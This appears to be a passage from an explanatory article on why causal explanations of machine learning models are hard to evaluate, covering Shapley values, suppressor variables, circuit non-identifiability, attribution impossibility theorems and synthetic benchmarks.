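# Why causal explanations of machine learning models are hard to evaluate: ground truth, human studies and proxy metrics compared

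## What a causal explanation of a model claims

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted until its outputs fit many examples. Lenders use such models to score applicants, and some American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A large model may have billions of these numbers, and a person could not learn why an applicant scored badly by reading them. Interpretability, or explainable AI, is the field that tries to explain why models produce the outputs they do.

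A causal explanation is a claim about what made the model produce an output, such as "This applicant scored low because of the postcode." That claim can be false even when there is a real pattern of low scores among applicants from that postcode. Evaluating a causal explanation means finding out whether the causal claim is correct.

### Three kinds of causal question

Much of the vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels.

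The lowest level is association, which describes how seeing one thing changes what we should expect of another. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x holds. For example, a shop's sales records are enough to show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.

Intervention comes next. It means setting a variable to a chosen value and letting the rest of the system run. Pearl writes the probability of y after setting x as P(y | do(x)). For example, a shop may want to predict how doubling a price would affect sales. Its records from times of high prices may be misleading, because whatever led it to raise prices, such as a shortage, may also have changed how customers behaved.

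A counterfactual question is about a single case that has already happened. In Pearl's example, Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary, and the question is what he would earn if he had finished college. P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that the facts were x′ and y′.

If we can use a model of the world to answer counterfactual questions, we can also use it to answer questions at the other two levels. The reverse does not hold. Observational data alone, however plentiful, cannot settle a question about intervention. Experiments alone cannot settle a counterfactual question either, because a doctor who has given a patient a drug cannot see how the same illness would have gone without it.

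A structural causal model can answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals. It is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. To compute a counterfactual for a particular case, one first sets the noise to values consistent with what happened in that case, then makes the replacement and recomputes the variables.

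A trained neural network already has this form. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Network Attributions* that each neuron's value is a function of neurons in the layer below, while the input neurons take their values from outside the network and may be correlated because they share common causes. Substituting the equations into one another removes the hidden layers and leaves the output as a function of the inputs alone. Researchers in medicine or economics have to guess at the equations, but anyone with access to a network can look them up, set an input, run the network again and read off the result. However, the network has no equations for how the inputs are related to each other, such as why income and postcode are correlated among applicants.

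### A loan scorer

Take a bank that scores applicants by the formula

f = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × savings,

with both amounts in thousands of pounds. The model also receives a postcode, but the formula has no term for it. Half of the applicants live in the north of the city and earn 50 on average; the other half live in the south and earn 30. Average savings are 10 in both districts. The bank lends to anyone who scores 20 or more.

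| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much higher do northern applicants score than southern ones? | 28 − 18 | 10 |
| How much does the average score change if we set everyone's postcode to north instead of south? | 23 − 23 | 0 |
| How much does it change if we set everyone's income to 41 instead of 40? | 23.5 − 23 | 0.5 |
| A southern applicant with income 30 and savings 10 scored 18. What would the score have been with an income of 34? | 17 + 3 | 20, so a loan |

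Postcode predicts the score well but has no effect on it. The whole gap of 10 between the districts comes from income.

The second and third rows of the table are average causal effects. For a variable X with two values, the average causal effect on an outcome Y is

E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)],

where E stands for the average over all cases. For a variable with many values, somebody has to choose what to compare with. Chattopadhyay and colleagues subtract a baseline, by default the average of E[Y | do(X = x)] over the whole range of x. If incomes run evenly from 20 to 60, that baseline is 23, and an income of 50 has an effect of 28 − 23 = 5. Measured against an income of 30, the same 50 has an effect of 10. Both figures are right, and they answer different questions.

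The effect of "income" can also mean either the effect of changing a person's actual income or the effect of changing only the number given to the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a person's true feature from the value entered into the algorithm. An applicant who moved north might find a better-paid job there, and the score would rise. Overwriting the postcode field leaves out that effect, which is correct if the question is about the model. Similarly, suppose that each extra thousand pounds of income leads people to save another 200. Then a thousand more in income adds 0.5 directly and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 through savings, or 0.56 in total. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) defines the direct, indirect and total effects of a network's inputs in this way. The claim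 "income adds 0.5" is therefore complete only if it comes with its estimand, the exact quantity it is meant to report. Whether postcode counts as important at all depends on which of several competing definitions of "important" is used.

### Four forms of explanation

Causal explanations take several forms, and each form requires different things to be true for the explanation to be correct.

The most familiar kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. Another kind measures the effect of a concept that corresponds to no single input, such as the presence of a car in a photograph. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines this as the average causal effect of the concept on the classifier's output. In a small experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell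 horizontal bars from vertical ones, on images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Changing a bar's colour did not change the network's answer, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an older method that relies on correlation, still gave colour an importance score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues could be sure the effect was zero because they had drawn the bars themselves and could change only the colour. Nobody can remove the cars from a street scene that precisely, so for harder images they used a second model to generate approximate edits.

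A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form for people such as loan applicants, who might be told that they were refused because their income was £30,000 and that with £45,000 they would have got the loan. Ideally the change is as small as possible, and there may be several good ones. The southern applicant in the table could also have reached a score of 20 by having savings of about 16.7. Wachter and colleagues' version is narrower than a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. It holds every other variable constant and uses no knowledge of how the world works, whereas a counterfactual about the applicant's life would let savings grow along with income.

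The third form describes the inside of the network. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a given behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but these facts give people no understanding. The aim is to find a simpler algorithm that people can follow and that still matches what the network does. The evidence typically comes from ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component and seeing how the output changes.

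Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that papers often present evidence from one of Pearl's levels as if it supported a claim at a higher one. They use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If some internal activations predict refusal, that is an association, and it does not show that the model computes refusal there. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is an effect of intervention for the prompts tested. It does not show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of attack. A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as which internal change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its defences.

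Finally, a language model can explain its own decisions in writing. When asked why it turned down an application, it may answer that the savings were too low. This is a causal claim, and it may be true. But the model produced it the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that low savings caused the rejection.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can therefore be good in two different ways. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. In that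 situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. In the loan example, an official who knows the city might well believe that postcode decided the outcome, and the ten-point difference between the districts would seem to support that belief.

An explanation can help people even if it is unfaithful to the model, so testing whether it helps does not test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights has anything to do with how the model works.

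They also argue that people should not be asked to rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That seems right for opaque models, though a person can judge an explanation of a formula as short as the loan scorer. Their other proposal is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation loses information by simplifying and will not match the model on some inputs.

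Faithfulness and plausibility may still be correlated in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared them for explanations written by language models and found a positive correlation on two datasets. But the sample was small and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility, so the result is weak support for using one quality as a guide to the other.

### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

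*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out the standard classification of evaluations, which divides them by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task. For example, a bank might give explanations to its loan officers and count how many of the model's mistakes they catch. An important comparison is how well explanations written by other people help the officers do the same task. This is the most direct test of whether an explanation serves its purpose, but it is also the slowest and most expensive.

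Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. Researchers might show volunteers two explanations and ask which is better, or show them an applicant's details with an explanation and ask what the model's output was, whether or not that output was correct. Choosing the better explanation measures plausibility, whereas predicting the output tests whether the explanation carries information about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore list the prediction task among the ways researchers have tried to assess faithfulness.

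Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal metric, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such metrics most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property being measured is worth having. They leave as an open problem how to link the three kinds of evaluation so that scores on a metric help predict performance in real use.

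Later authors have used the third category differently. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of NLP research, uses "functionally-grounded" for tests of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim used the term for tests that stand in for how well people can understand an explanation. A functionally-grounded score may therefore measure either one, and readers have to check the formula to find out which. The survey also reports that NLP researchers rarely carry out application-grounded evaluation.

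*Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, a survey by Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), argues that interpretability is hard to evaluate because researchers do not agree on what it is. It argues that causal interpretability is even harder to evaluate because there is no ground truth, that is, no set of correct causal explanations to compare with. The survey reviews commonly used datasets, including 1,000 German loan applications, five years of records from the lender LendingClub and a collection of American decisions on reoffending. None includes correct counterfactual explanations or the true average causal effect of a model's components on its decisions. Researchers therefore use proxy metrics, such as how few features a counterfactual explanation changes and how varied a set of explanations is.

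Moraffah and colleagues describe evaluating explanations of a model's components as an open problem. They report that a common practice is to list the components with the largest measured causal effects. This practice uses the method's own output as evidence that the method works.

Some causal claims about a model are easy to check, however. For example, running a loan model on a counterfactual application shows whether the model would approve it. The test doesn't show whether a real applicant could have made the change, or why that change should count as the explanation rather than another that would also have worked.

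## Why a trained model has no agreed correct explanation

A trained model has no agreed correct explanation to check other explanations against, even though anyone who has the model can rerun it with one thing changed. Such reruns seem to avoid what *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that we cannot observe the same case both with and without a change. A doctor, for example, cannot see how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment.

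All the facts about a trained model are available, but an explanation is a short summary of them, and people disagree about what it should report. Even when they agree, several incompatible summaries may fit the same facts, or models that behave in opposite ways may share the same summary.

### Importance has several definitions

A model has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and computes f = x₁ OR x₂, which is 1 if at least one input is 1. Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is 1, and the baseline, the value that stands for an absent feature, is 0. How important was x₁ to that output?

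If we delete x₁ by setting it to 0, the output stays at 1 because x₂ is still 1. Deleting x₂ alone makes no difference either. By this test neither feature matters, yet deleting both changes the output from 1 to 0. If we instead start with both features absent, adding either one raises the output from 0 to 1, so each feature scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output.

The Shapley value is a compromise between these answers. It comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost among the players who incurred it. Imagine that the features join one at a time in a random order, and credit each feature with the change in the output when it joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

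φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S join before i. The two features in the OR model can join in two orders. In each order, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0, so both features have a Shapley value of 0.5.

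*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) applies the same numbers to two identical models instead of two features. Each model gets 0.5, although either could be removed without any loss, and the paper counts this as a failure to detect redundancy. That criticism is fair if the aim is to decide what to remove, but it matters less if the aim is to divide credit for the result.

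The main argument for the Shapley value is a theorem, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sets out. Only the Shapley value meets all of these conditions:

- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets no credit.
- **Anonymity:** renaming the features does not change their scores.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the total.
- **Linearity:** if v is the sum of two functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

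The Shapley uniqueness theorem settles how to divide the credit among features once somebody has chosen the value function v. But most models cannot run with a feature missing, so somebody has to decide what "absent" means. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several choices. One can replace the missing feature with a fixed baseline value or with values drawn at random from other cases. The conditional version instead averages the model's output over the cases that share the values of the features that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the results differ so much that the uniqueness theorem becomes meaningless.

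| How x₁ OR x₂ is scored at (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one feature, keep the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one feature to an empty input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value, absent inputs drawn as 0 or 1 with equal chance | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The conditional version can even give credit to a feature that the model does not use. For the loan scorer, f = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × savings, suppose that everyone in the north earns 50, everyone in the south earns 30 and everyone has savings of 10. A northern applicant scores 28, which is 5 above the average. Either income or postcode alone is enough to predict that score, so the two features split the credit as in the OR model and get 2.5 each, although the formula has no term for postcode. With a fixed baseline income of 40, income gets 5 and postcode gets 0.

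Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model did not use seven of its ten features, but the conditional version gave all seven non-zero scores. From such scores, an auditor might wrongly conclude that a model was using a forbidden feature. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that a pixel that matches the baseline can never get credit. If black stands for "absent", a model that recognises a black shape will appear to rely on everything except the shape.

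These differences can reverse the meaning of an explanation. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied four attribution methods to one prediction that a person had diabetes. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, gave body mass index a negative score, which counts as evidence against diabetes. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, gave it a positive score.

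Even a linear model has no agreed correct explanation. Researchers often use its coefficients as the correct explanation for every case, but Rawal and colleagues object that an explanation of one prediction should depend on the case. The loan scorer's coefficient for savings is 0.3 for every applicant, but if an applicant has exactly average savings, savings account for none of the difference between their score and the average score.

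Researchers also have to choose a baseline for internal components, and whether a component counts as a cause can depend on that choice. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because the neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question. The model's performance depends on this steady signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carries information about any particular city.

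### The data and the model can disagree

The word "correct" is also ambiguous. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates two kinds of ground truth. Ground truth about the data means the features that determine the correct label in the process that generated the data, while ground truth about the model means the features that change the trained model's output. The two can differ even when the model is perfectly accurate.

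Let y be the correct label, either 1 or −1, and let n be random noise that has nothing to do with y. The model receives two inputs:

x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n.

x₁ is like a microphone that picks up a voice and some traffic, and x₂ is like one that picks up only the traffic. The model f = x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise and always recovers the label y. Here x₂ is a suppressor variable, an input that has no statistical relation to the label but helps a model by removing noise from another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse this kind of case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*.

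Guessing y from x₂ alone is no better than chance, but the model needs x₂. If y is −1 and n is 3, the inputs are 2 and 3, and the model correctly outputs −1. Setting x₂ to 0 changes the output to 2, which has the wrong sign.

Wilming and colleagues adopt a tentative, data-based definition in which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that standard, x₂ should score zero. They derived formulas for the scores popular methods give in a more general version of the example, and most methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score. One exception was the "pattern" method, which measures how each input varies together with the model's output. In the simple example, the output equals y and x₂ is unrelated to y, so x₂ scores zero.

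*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes how crediting suppressors can do harm. A counterfactual explanation may recommend changing a suppressor, which would alter the model's output but not the real outcome. A method that cannot distinguish suppressors from features associated with the label also cannot help find confounders, which influence both the inputs and the label.

This is a good argument against using attributions to learn about the world, but not for the claim that a score for x₂ misdescribes the model. An engineer who unplugged the second microphone after hearing it was unimportant would break the system. A scientist who took its score as evidence that traffic affects what people say would also be mistaken. "Related to the label" is itself ambiguous, because x₂ helps predict y once we know x₁. Some benchmarks deliberately include suppressors, and which methods do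 well on them depends on the ground truth the designers chose.

### Some interventions need inputs that nobody has

A researcher can easily overwrite an income field, but a written CV usually has no gender field to overwrite. To measure the effect of gender on a model that screens CVs, the researcher needs the CV that the same person would have had if their gender had been different. That CV can't be observed, so the fundamental problem of causal inference applies here too. Someone would have to write the CV before the model could score it.

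*CausaLM* (2020), a method for estimating the effect of concepts such as gender and race on a language model, acknowledges that counterfactual texts for these concepts are not usually available. For some datasets, researchers can generate them and compute the concept's average causal effect directly.

One way to get the missing texts is to ask people to write them. For *CEBaB* (Abraham and D'Oosterlinck, 2022), people edited restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the service. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), the editors worked from 2,299 original reviews, and the finished dataset has 15,089 texts. That paper calls the edited reviews "approximate counterfactuals". The caution is justified because two editors will word the same complaint differently, and a model may respond to the wording as well as to the complaint.

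Software can produce the texts more cheaply, but it has a similar problem. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) changes gender in a model's internal representation of a text and converts the result back into words. The conversion sometimes changes numbers or place names too, so a difference in the model's output may come from these accidental changes.

However good the editing, researchers must still decide which details to change. If they change an applicant from a woman to a man, for example, they could also change the school he attended or reduce the time he took off for children. Holding those details fixed measures the direct effect of the stated gender, while letting them change measures its total effect. More recently, researchers have written down a structural causal model for the text and derived the counterfactuals from it. *LIBERTy* (2026), which builds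 a benchmark this way, compared four sets of instructions for producing counterfactuals, each with different rules about which other concepts could change. The correct answer is known in such a benchmark, but only relative to the causal model that the researchers wrote.

### Many explanations fit one behaviour

Even if researchers agree on the question and have all the inputs they need, the evidence may support more than one answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence determines it uniquely. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, neither is identifiable. Likewise, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes the agreed tests.

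Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of a network's internal mechanism are identifiable in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. The network in their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, including "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A without B, or B without A". A mechanistic explanation should say which steps the network carries out, and where.

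Researchers usually look for such an explanation in one of two ways. Some first find a circuit and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues imitated this approach by running each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and keeping those that computed XOR without error. They found 85 such circuits. They then looked for ways to assign every neuron in a circuit a logical operation consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

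Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and search for the neurons that carry it out. The team tried this approach with two algorithms, looking for mappings between each algorithm's steps and groups of neurons. A mapping counted as perfect if replacing the neurons' values with those from another input always changed the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicted, a test known as interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm, not counting those that a larger mapping already covered. By the field's standards, the network was therefore carrying out both algorithms, in many places at once.

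Some of these interpretations differ less than one might expect from the totals. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a similar network. The first two differ only at the output neuron, which computes "not A" in one and "B and not A" in the other, where A and B are now the values from the layer below. These operations give different results only when A and B are both 0, which never happens in the circuit. Other interpretations differ on inputs that do occur, because they set the threshold between 0 and 1 at different activations. The same neuron then counts as "on" in one interpretation and "off" in another.

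When the team then increased each hidden layer from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These counts exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

The researchers trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer to compute between one and six logical functions at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of functions rose to four, then showed no clear change. A network with more tasks has less spare capacity, so the result gives some reason to hope that large models, which perform many tasks, are less ambiguous than a network that only computes XOR.

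Evidence from larger networks is mixed. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Yavuz studied how language models with about one to two billion parameters answer two-step questions. One such question requires identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before reaching the answer, Scar. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 selected neurons with their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In most cases the model then gave the intermediate answer, which is Simba in this example.

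Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the last. Yavuz judged these subsets by whether the model came to prefer the first word of the intermediate answer, and did not check the text it then generated.

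In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring interpretation of such results. They automatically extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, using prompts whose words ranged from common to rare. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, and so did circuits from repeated runs on words of similar frequency. But a circuit extracted from one group of words usually worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

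Makou and colleagues conclude that the search method picks one circuit from a set of interchangeable ones. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests told them apart. Two different circuits may therefore describe the same computation. The XOR network is more troubling because its explanations differed in their algorithms as well as their neurons.

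### One attribution fits many behaviours

Two models can also behave in opposite ways and receive the same explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this affects every attribution method with two popular properties.

A method is complete if the scores for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output over the baseline:

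Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where φⱼ is the score of feature j and X is drawn from the baseline. A method is linear, in the sense used here, if it treats separate contributions separately. When the model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), the score of feature j must be the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. SHAP is both complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients under mild conditions.

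Two hypothetical loan models, A and B, use income as their only feature. An applicant earns 40, and the baseline income is 20. Model A's score rises steadily, from 15 at an income of 20 to 20 at 40 and 25 at 60. Model B's score rises from 15 at an income of 20 to 25 at 30, then falls to 20 at 40 and 10 at 60. A complete attribution method must assign income the whole difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, which is 20 − 15 = 5 for both models. But a pay rise from 40 to 60 would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B.

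The theorem makes this general. Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways the model behaves as one feature varies within a small range around x, such as rising or falling. The user sees only the attribution, and may use any rule to turn it into an answer. Let specificity be the probability of a correct answer when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity the probability of a correct answer when the second is. Both are worst cases over all the models that behave in that way. Then, for any complete and linear method,

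specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit. The theorem requires the baseline to include some values outside the small range and the class of models to be flexible enough to bend there. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

The proof builds a pair of models like A and B:

1. Take a model that depends on feature j alone. By linearity and completeness, the feature's score must be fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].
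2. The behaviour near x fixes the first term. The second is an average over the baseline, so it also depends on what the model does far from x.
3. Bend the function outside the small range until the average takes whatever value is needed. The score can now be any number at all, while the behaviour near x stays the same.
4. Do this once for a rising function and once for a falling one, and give both a score of zero. The user sees the same attribution in both cases and must respond in the same way, so any gain in accuracy on one model is a loss on the other.

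Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that real training could plausibly produce such awkward pairs. They first examined a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution differed from the sign of the curve's slope at x = 1 more than a quarter of the time.

They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to tell if raising a feature would increase the model's output more than lowering it would, and if the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. They established the right answers by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and rerunning the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler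 methods that use only the model's behaviour near x, such as its slope, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to chance.

People do draw such conclusions from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival in the trial, a conclusion those values do not support. The theorem does not rule out other uses of attributions. A Shapley value is a correct average over many comparisons with the baseline, and the mistake is to use it to answer a question about small changes to one case.

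Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then asking the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near x, one can try many values of it and see whether the output moves. Suppose that the output can never change by more than L times the change in the input, and that we want to detect a change of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. They prove that n runs of the model are enough for a test that never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

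1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for ten features the same test needs roughly 20,000 runs. The method also requires a question precise enough to test, and "why did the model do this?" is too vague on its own.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

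The lack of a single correct explanation may not matter. On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model, and several explanations may do that equally well. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities and make the same predictions, without needing to decide which is true. Likewise, an engineer who wants to switch off an unwanted behaviour may not care that a different set of neurons would also have worked.

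Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of tests is informative only if it carries over to others. They cite edits that changed a fact in a language model but failed when someone rephrased the question, and probes (small classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations) that stopped working on new kinds of data. Two explanations may agree on every prompt researchers tried but disagree on the next one. For models A and B above, the attribution accounts for the difference between incomes of 20 and 40 but doesn't indicate what happens at 41.

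They do not demand a single true explanation. Instead they propose that researchers state the estimand of every causal claim, along with two other things:

- **The intervention class** is the set of changes to the model or its inputs needed to measure the estimand.
- **The equivalence class** is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart.

For the OR model, the claim that setting only x₁ to 0 leaves the output for the input (1, 1) unchanged specifies the estimand and the intervention, and anyone who checks it will agree. A similarly specific claim about the XOR network would be "this is one of 85 circuits that each compute XOR on its own" rather than "this is the circuit".

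The equivalence class depends on which interventions are possible. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. How small the class has to be depends on the purpose. Locating a group of related concepts may be enough to steer a model's behaviour, but editing a single fact requires locating that fact separately.

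Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often papers claim more than they show. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. For example, a paper might call a set of components "the circuit" after an experiment that had not ruled out other sets. This was a pilot study, and the researchers inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

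Stating the equivalence class is the hardest part of the proposal. Méloux and colleagues could list the alternatives because their networks were tiny, and Yavuz could because there were only 12 neurons. For a large model, the list is far too long to compute. Joshi and colleagues draw on mathematical results that show which concepts a method can recover under stated assumptions. One such method learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respect. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method cannot separate them, however much data it receives. Researchers would then know they need pairs in which only one changes.

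## Test data built with known causes

When the correct explanation of a model is unknown, researchers can build data with known causes. A researcher writes a rule, generates examples that follow it, trains a model on them and checks whether an explanation method recovers the rule. The rule serves as synthetic ground truth, a correct explanation that the researcher knows because they built the data or the model.

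### From a rule to a score

Most of these benchmarks follow the same steps:

1. Choose a rule that determines an example's label from some of its features.
2. Draw the features at random and use the rule to label each example.
3. Train a model on most of the examples and measure its accuracy on the rest.
4. Run an explanation method on the model's predictions.
5. Compare the explanations with the rule. For feature attributions, this usually means checking whether the features in the rule get higher scores than the others.

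*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) reviews several datasets built with known causes. In one of them, Orange Skin, each example consists of ten random numbers, and the label depends on the squares of the first four. Examples where those four are close to zero tend to fall in one class, and the other class surrounds them like the skin of an orange. A good explanation should assign importance to the first four features and none to the other six.

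The same approach works for pictures. For *TWO4TWO* (2021), Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt wrote software that draws two kinds of abstract animal, each made of eight blocks. Stretchy has both pairs of arms set outwards, while Peaky has one pair set inwards. A researcher can plant extra clues, for instance by making Peakies blue more often than Stretchies. The animals are abstract because people have their own ideas about real ones. In an earlier study with photographs of horses, some participants began reasoning about riding equipment.

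A planted clue is most useful for testing an explanation method if the model relies on the clue and people tend to miss it. Schuessler and colleagues showed 30 people a grid of images sorted by the model's output, without any other explanation. Only 43% noticed that the model used colour, and 47% that it used the animal's rotation. Researchers can test whether an explanation method helps more people find these clues.

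Synthetic data also make some quantities easier to compute. A conditional Shapley value requires the model's average output over all cases that share certain feature values, and a real dataset may contain very few such cases. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, draw the features from distributions with known formulas, so they can compute these averages directly. They can also increase the correlation between features while keeping everything else fixed, to see which methods get worse.

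### When the model has not learned the rule

The third step is the weak point of the procedure because a model can be accurate without having learned the rule. Suppose a researcher generates loan data by the rule "applicants who earn 40 or more repay", and everyone in the north earns 50 while everyone in the south earns 30. A model that uses only postcode, lending to all northerners and no southerners, will be right every time. A researcher who compares explanations of this model with the rule will reject the correct explanation, that the model relies on postcode, and accept the false one, that it relies on income.

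When an explanation disagrees with the rule, either the explanation or the model may be at fault. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem. One benchmark consists of clusters of points, and its designers chose at random which features matter in each cluster. They did not choose the horizontal feature for one cluster, but a network trained on the data had its nearest decision boundary along that feature, so it did matter to the network.

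Varying the features independently will reveal the problem, but testing the model on more data from the same generator will not. If some northerners had earned 30, the postcode model would have made mistakes. However, a benchmark with no correlated features leaves out one of the main reasons attribution methods disagree on real data.

### What counts as correct when there are suppressors

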